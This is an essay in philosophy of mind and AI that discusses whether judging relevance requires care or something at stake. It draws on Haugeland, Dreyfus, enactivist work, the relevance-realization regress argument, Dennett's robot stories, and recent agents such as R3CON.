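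Haugeland was writing about how people understand stories. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, he thought that guilt, shame and embarrassment give many events their point. He thought only a reader whose sense of self can be diminished by experience will follow what people say about such events. One of his examples is translating an account of an embarrassing incident into German, which he thought required understanding the embarrassment. For instance, "I could have died" expresses embarrassment in a story about a dinner party but physical danger in a story about a cliff.

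This claim has turned out badly as a prediction about translation, because language models translate such stories well. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) points out that these models also explain jokes and hold open conversations, which many philosophers had thought only minds with bodies could do. Haugeland could answer that the models rely on text written by people who know what embarrassment is like. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends a stronger reading, on which understanding anything requires caring and taking responsibility. Even a flawless translation then wouldn't show that the model understood the story. But no translation could count against this stronger claim either, so we can learn little from it about what machines can do.

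Hubert Dreyfus, who had described the regress of contexts, returned to the problem in 2007 in "Why Heideggerian AI Failed". By then, some researchers had stopped giving machines a stored description of the world. Rodney Brooks built robots whose sensors controlled their movements almost directly. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote a program that played a video game by responding to things such as "the bee that is chasing me". Dreyfus objected that the builders had still chosen in advance what each machine could respond to, so nothing new could become relevant to it.

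He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit recognises smells. In this model, the brain activity that follows the smell of a carrot depends on what the smell has meant to the rabbit, so the rabbit doesn't register a neutral smell first and then look up its importance. The activity also changes as the rabbit learns other smells.

Dreyfus thought the frame problem doesn't arise for people because they are already at home in a familiar world. As Physics World explains his view, putting a frame around a situation turns it into an artificial world, which is useful for playing chess, but no "frame of all frames" could cover every situation. He concluded that a machine would need a body much like a human one, along with human needs, pleasures, pains and culture, before things could be significant to it as they are to people.

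That conclusion is more about being similar to humans than about having something at stake. A robot with a bat's needs would have plenty at stake, but it would be hopeless in a kitchen because it would attend to the wrong things. If a machine mainly needs a human sense of what is important, it can get a good deal of that from human text, which hardly anyone expected in 2007. A cook's brain may have to select the relevant features of her kitchen even though she doesn't notice herself doing it.

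### What a living system has at stake

Dreyfus took human needs for granted. Enactive philosophers, who regard cognition as part of how living things stay alive, try to explain why a need makes anything significant. Evan Thompson's example in *Mind in Life* (2007) is a bacterium that swims towards sucrose. Chemically, sucrose is just a molecule, and it is food only for an organism that can metabolize it. So the bacterium's way of staying alive makes the sucrose significant.

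A living cell is precarious, meaning it ceases to exist unless its own activity keeps it going. Its membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes make the materials for the membrane. If either process stops for long, so does the other, and the cell soon falls apart. A kitchen robot, by contrast, stays intact when it stops working.

Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a cell can produce and maintain itself without anything being better or worse for it. Suppose a bacterium dies when the concentration of some poison reaches 10. It is just as alive at 9 as at 2, so self-production alone gives it no reason to turn round at 9. For 9 to be worse for it than 2, the bacterium must also be able to register that it is approaching the limit and act to avoid it, an ability Di Paolo calls adaptivity.

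Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned these ideas into two requirements for artificial agents:

- Self-constitution: the system's own processes produce and maintain the organisation that makes it a distinct system.
- Adaptivity: the system regulates its interaction with its surroundings so as to avoid conditions that would destroy that organisation.

They argue that a system that was adaptive and constituted itself would have its own perspective on the world. A kitchen robot that returns to its charger before the battery runs out has something like adaptivity, as do programs with homeostatic rewards. But a factory made the robot and a technician maintains it, so it doesn't constitute itself.

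Nobody has built a machine that clearly meets both requirements. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, note that scientists can't yet build even a fully autonomous cell from scratch. The obvious test would be to compare two robots that differ only in whether they are precarious. Until someone can do that, the case for care rests mostly on argument.

### The regress argument

The most detailed argument is in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, by Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024). One of them, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, uses "relevance realization" to mean the process of finding what matters in a situation. The paper starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has specified all the possibilities, while in a large world nobody has, and clues are often scarce, ambiguous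 or misleading.

Suppose a kitchen robot detects an unfamiliar smell. In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classic theory of problem solving, a problem has a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions for getting from one to the other. The smell comes with none of these. It could be burnt toast, faulty wiring or a neighbour's barbecue. Each would make different facts relevant and different actions sensible, so the robot has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it.

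Rules of thumb don't remove the difficulty, because of the regress that Dreyfus described. To apply a rule such as "if something is burning, turn off the cooker", the robot must first recognise that kind of situation. It could instead search for the best way to frame the problem, but then it would need a list of possible frames, another search to decide what belongs on the list, and so on without end.

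Jaeger and colleagues add that nobody could write such a list for a large world. The features that might matter are indefinite in number and perhaps infinite. The ones that do matter share no property by which a program could recognise them, and nobody can say in advance how they relate to one another. An algorithm therefore always works inside a frame that a programmer has provided, even in machine learning, where the frame is less explicit. Jaeger (2023) had made the stronger claim, in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, that an algorithm can't switch frames because its world consists only of its instructions and data.

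Organisms cope with undefined problems, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms can't rely entirely on algorithms. An organism has to keep making its own parts or die. This gives it a goal that nobody assigned, and the right thing for it to do is what keeps it alive. Given that goal, its body determines much of what is relevant to it. Water is like thick syrup to a microscopic paramecium, which has to drill through it. The thickness hardly affects a porpoise, which instead has to deal with how the water flows around it.

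### Where the regress stops

The robot's difficulty with the smell is real, and nobody has a list of everything that could matter in a kitchen. But even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that no formal theory can capture relevance completely. Jaeger and colleagues compare this to Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, yet mathematicians still get a great deal done with such systems. Organisms also misjudge relevance, as moths do when they circle a street lamp. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate the way organisms judge relevance, and claim only that the imitation will always miss something. A robot that misjudged one kitchen in a thousand would satisfy most owners, so it matters how much the imitation misses, and that is a question for experiments.

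The regress also depends on the agent framing a problem by searching through possible frames. A trained neural network doesn't have to search. MuZero's network turned a screen of pixels into a hidden state without comparing alternative descriptions, because training had already settled which differences between screens it would respond to. Something similar presumably happens in a frog, which snaps at a fly without first comparing descriptions of it.

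A defender of the regress argument can answer that programmers provided MuZero's pixels, actions and reward. The frog also had its eyes, muscles and hunger before it caught its first fly, so the answer is stronger when applied to whole species. Bats evolved sonar without anyone deciding that distance mattered, whereas engineers had to give self-driving cars lidar.

A more serious weakness is that wanting to stay alive doesn't stop the regress. The things that can affect survival are at least as hard to list as the things that can affect a supply of pebbles. Daniel Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a story about a robot whose only task is to fend for itself. The robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the battery out on a wagon, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. When its bomb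 explodes, it has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The next robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore when its bomb explodes.

All these robots needed the battery, but they had no way to identify the few facts relevant to that need. Making the need more their own would not have helped them identify those facts.

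Jaeger and colleagues propose that an organism manages this by maintaining opposed strategies, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones, and switching between them according to what works. They compare this to natural selection. The account is sensible, but reinforcement learning also tries alternatives and keeps the successful ones, and Heylighen describes it as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. Jaeger and colleagues think the resemblance is superficial, because an organism's goals, actions and opportunities keep changing one another in ways that no algorithm can fully capture. Autotelic agents, which invent their own goals, do a limited version of this under a fixed criterion. It is much harder to show whether organisms do something that no program could do.

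### The argument as premises

Without the biology, the case for care looks like this:

1. Open-ended competence requires an agent to judge what is relevant.
2. Things are relevant only in relation to a concern.
3. A concern that a designer assigned covers only what the designer framed.
4. So an agent with open-ended competence needs a concern of its own.

Few people would deny that open-ended competence requires an agent with limited time and memory to judge what is relevant. An agent with unlimited computing power could examine everything, but no such agent exists.

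Relevance also seems to be linked to concern, but the link holds for thin goals too. Jaeger and colleagues say that the relevance of a feature depends on the organism's goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them. This is close to the definition by expected return, under which a feature is relevant to the extent that using it improves the result. By either standard, low tide is relevant to the pebble collector. Jaeger and colleagues would object that the collector doesn't truly want pebbles, and that nothing can be relevant to a system that doesn't truly want anything.

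When a vet examines a limping dog, the dog's joints are relevant and its colour isn't. A vet who cares only about the fee can identify the relevant facts as well as a devoted one, because the joints are relevant to the dog's recovery regardless of who wants it to recover. A vet who doesn't care may look less carefully, but a designer can get a robot to look more carefully by increasing the reward for finding things.

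The argument relies mostly on the premise about assigned concerns, which confuses specifying a goal with specifying everything that bears on it. A robot rewarded for a clean kitchen can learn that a dripping pipe is relevant, even if its designer never thought about floods. Similarly, R1-Zero learned to check its work, although its designers rewarded correct answers and not checking.

The CoinRun agents are the best evidence for the premise, since they learned only what mattered in the levels their designers provided. But more varied levels largely fixed the problem, even though the designers still assigned the goal. The limit therefore seems to come from an agent's experience and how it generalises, not from who gave it the goal. It is hard to predict how far a particular agent will generalise, which is a good reason to be cautious about relying on it.

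Even if the premise were true, the conclusion would follow only if an agent's own concerns covered a wider range of situations than assigned ones. But evolved concerns have similar limits. Heylighen mentions animals that eat a poisonous fruit because it tastes sweet. Natural selection fitted the taste for sweetness to the fruits that the animals' ancestors encountered, much as training fitted the CoinRun agents to coins beside walls.

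Having a body at stake offers one advantage that the premises leave out, which is that evolution can correct mistakes nobody has noticed. Suppose the kitchen robot's inspector looks only for dirt, and the robot's brush is slowly scratching the plates. The reward stays the same, so nothing corrects the robot until a person notices the scratches. But anything that damages a squirrel makes it weaker, even if no one has thought to list that kind of damage.

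This correction is slow and usually comes too late for the squirrel that made the mistake. It also covers only what harms squirrels. Caring about its own survival would give a robot no more reason to notice the scratches, because the plates aren't part of its body. A machine that has to serve other people's concerns might even be distracted by having its own.

### Care and competent behaviour

The claim that relevance requires care can mean that a system that doesn't care will behave incompetently in unfamiliar situations, that only care explains why some things count as relevant and others don't, or that nothing matters to a system that doesn't care. Test results are mainly evidence about the first claim, and recent ones count against it.

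Jaeger wrote in 2023 that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity or ill-defined situations, and that he saw no realistic prospect of this changing. He added that "there are no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct". But language models explain puns quite well, and some now win many of the games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. Jaeger can call this mimicry, but a system that reliably mimics competence is competent in its behaviour.

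R3CON, the system that found Dracula's victims, is a particularly awkward case for him. Theologitis and colleagues based its design on Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization. They even cite Jaeger and colleagues for the idea that relevance emerges through interaction with the surroundings, though Jaeger and colleagues deny that an algorithm can fully capture the process.

In R3CON, a language model interacts with the documents by reading them twice. On the second reading, it doesn't see its earlier summary of the document, so that a mistaken first impression doesn't persist. The model then chooses a structure that suits the question, such as a table or a graph, and fills it in from the original documents. A coding agent then uses the summaries and this structure to find the answer.

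Theologitis and colleagues also tested R3CON without the relevance summaries and without the chosen structure. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly on CorpusQA and Loong, two benchmarks whose questions require evidence from many documents.

| Version | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| Full R3CON | 70.6% | 37.4% |
| Without the relevance summaries | 52.6% | 24.0% |
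| Without the chosen structure | 63.2% | 33.0% |
| Strongest of nine rivals | 50.8% | 29.0% |

The relevance summaries made the biggest difference. On Loong, R3CON's lead over its rivals was greatest for questions that required following a chain of evidence or grouping documents, though it still got most of the questions wrong. On CorpusQA, it scored 71%, compared with 70% for the coding program Claude Code running a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. R3CON's run cost $439 and Claude Code's cost $1,625.

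So a program with nothing at stake can revise its judgement of what is relevant as it reads more. Jaeger and colleagues could fairly reply that a fixed set of documents and a stated question make a small world. R3CON finds what is relevant to a problem someone else has posed, whereas the robot with the strange smell has to notice that there is a problem. The ARC-AGI-3 games are closer to the robot's situation, since players have to discover the goal, but they can assume that there is one.

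Heylighen takes a position in between, on which competence requires values but a system can acquire them from creatures that care. He defines values as systematic preferences and thinks that any intelligence needs them as filters, because it would otherwise face far too many possibilities. Even someone buying a household product could consider its price, safety, reliability, beauty, bulk and sustainability, and no formula combines these precisely. Language models get their filters from human text, so they have what he calls acquired preferences, but no inherent values.

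Heylighen uses this to argue against the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. In his view, a machine with intelligence but no values would be lost among the possibilities, so a superintelligence that wants only paperclips is not a realistic danger. His argument underestimates what an agent can learn from a simple goal. AlphaZero's only goal was to win, and it learned to ignore nearly all the moves it could make. Heylighen is probably right that an agent needs many filters in a complex world, and human text is a quick way to get them. But he doesn't show that the filters have to be human values, or that an agent couldn't develop them while pursuing paperclips.

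Some enactive philosophers now largely accept that machines can be competent. Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have the structure of human purposes without having any purpose itself. Others, including Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann, think that such a model is an impressive feat of engineering but hasn't mastered even language, which in their view involves embodiment, participation and precariousness. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, disagrees, and says he knows of nobody who claims that the models are complete in the way their argument supposes.

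It is less clear what an agent needs to stay competent for months or years without human help. Such an agent might have to notice damage that no one is measuring, and precariousness could help it do so. But no one has shown that precariousness does help, and a good set of damage sensors might work just as well.

### Care as an explanation

Care more plausibly explains why machines respond to some things and not others. Egg on a plate is relevant to the kitchen robot because it lowers the reward. It does so because the owners want clean plates, since dirty ones are disgusting and can make them ill. The explanation ends with the owners, who have something to lose, unlike the robot.

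Rewards reflect the concerns of the people behind them. OpenAI's team rewarded its Dota 2 program for collecting gold because the team wanted to win, and text prediction favours the distinctions that mattered to the people who wrote the text. If those concerns change, what is relevant changes too. A family that stops minding crumbs can change its cleaning robot's reward, and the robot will learn to ignore them, even though what the robot itself needs has not changed.

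Relevance can exist without anyone caring. Suppose a computer picks a robot's reward at random, and it turns out to be +1 for each plate that leans against a north wall. Although nobody wants this, compass readings would be relevant to the robot under the expected-return definition, and a capable robot would learn to use them. Someone's concern would help explain why a robot has a particular reward, but once the reward exists, the layout of the kitchen is enough to explain why compass readings are relevant to that reward.

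An enactive philosopher would say that this robot shows what is wrong with the definition, because nothing about the walls is good or bad *for* the robot. López-Díaz and Gershenson explain purpose in living things without relying on an outside user. A hammer gets its purpose from the person who uses it, whereas an enzyme's purpose is to help maintain the cell that produces it. This explains well why sugar counts as food for a bacterium, but it doesn't show that relevance needs this kind of explanation in every system.

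### Whether anything matters to the system

A robot might handle every kitchen perfectly without anything mattering to it. To find out whether anything matters to it, researchers would have to study how it maintains itself and what happens to it when it fails, as well as its behaviour. They would also need to know what it means to have a goal, and philosophers disagree about that.

Barandiaran and Almendros test language models against three conditions for agency. An agent must maintain itself as a distinct individual through its own activity, be the source of its interactions, and generate its own norms. They argue that a language model fails the first condition because its conversations do nothing to produce or maintain it, and the third because its goals come from elsewhere. It partly fails the second because it isn't the sustained source of its exchanges with people.

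Dennett thought that having a goal requires much less. People take what he called the intentional stance towards a system when they predict its behavior from the beliefs and desires it would be reasonable for it to have. In his account, if this works reliably, the system has goals, and there is no deeper fact about whether they are real. This fits how people treat chess programs, since a player who wants to beat one thinks about what the program is trying to do, not about its circuits.

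Dennett also told a story about goals that come from outside the agent. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century hibernates in a capsule and leaves a robot to protect the capsule. Because she can't foresee what will happen over 400 years, the robot has to find energy, avoid dangers, make plans and perhaps bargain with other robots. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are really hers, then human goals really belong to the genes that built human bodies to carry them into the next generation. He concluded that a goal's origin can't disqualify it as the agent's own.

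This argument, like the reply that squirrels didn't choose their hunger, answers objections about where a goal came from but does little to weaken the enactive view. The robot with the capsule might even meet that view's requirements if it had to make all its own parts.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, challenge the enactive view more directly. The team includes Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, who also co-wrote "Reward Is Enough". They take an account of agency that Barandiaran had developed with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde in 2009, set it out as four conditions, and argue that each depends on an observer's choices:

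- Individuality depends on where the observer draws the boundary. A person's stick can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, and the boundary of a learning program can include all of its neural network or only the last few layers.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- Whether it has goals depends on what the observer counts as a meaningful goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, and any behaviour at all is optimal for a reward that is always zero.
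- Whether it adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but it always responds in the same way to the same input.

If Abel and colleagues are right, one can't ask whether a robot is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and don't yet define a frame formally or say how to choose one. Still, where one draws the agent's boundary has practical consequences. For example, how well a model judges relevance in ARC-AGI-3 depends on how much of the surrounding software one counts as part of the agent.

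An enactive philosopher can reply that a cell makes the membrane that forms its boundary, whether or not anyone is watching. Speed depends on a frame of reference too, but all observers agree on whether two cars collide. Similarly, observers may disagree about whether a squirrel has goals, but they all have to predict that its body will break down without food. Abel and colleagues could accept this and still say that someone has to choose breakdown as the test of having a goal. That choice seems reasonable, but an engineer interested only in behaviour doesn't have to make it.

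López-Díaz and Gershenson think that a concept of agency becomes useless if any state that an observer can describe as preferred is enough for it. A flame, a thermostat and a cell would all qualify, and nobody could distinguish norms that a system generates from functions that a user imposes. But they also complain that enactive philosophers don't always specify what kind of internal organisation lets a creature anticipate events and act selectively. They propose four conditions to replace the single question of whether something is an agent:

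- Autonomy: the system regenerates the structures that govern its own processes.
- Goal-directedness: its activity favours its continued existence.
- Agency: it adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness: it can rebuild the senses, means of action and norms that define what it will need in future.

López-Díaz and Gershenson want researchers to test for these properties by intervening in a system. For example, one might damage a part and see whether the system replaces it. A kitchen robot might anticipate spills very well without regenerating any of its parts. They don't rule out machines in principle, since they deny that an internal purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

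An agent could pass such tests and still not care in Haugeland's sense. A bacterium constitutes itself and adapts, so it meets both of Froese and Ziemke's requirements, but it has no sense of self that embarrassment could diminish. A robot with as much at stake as a bacterium would have needs of its own and might look after its skin and battery better than today's robots do, but those needs would not help it understand why a guest at a dinner party could feel intensely ashamed.
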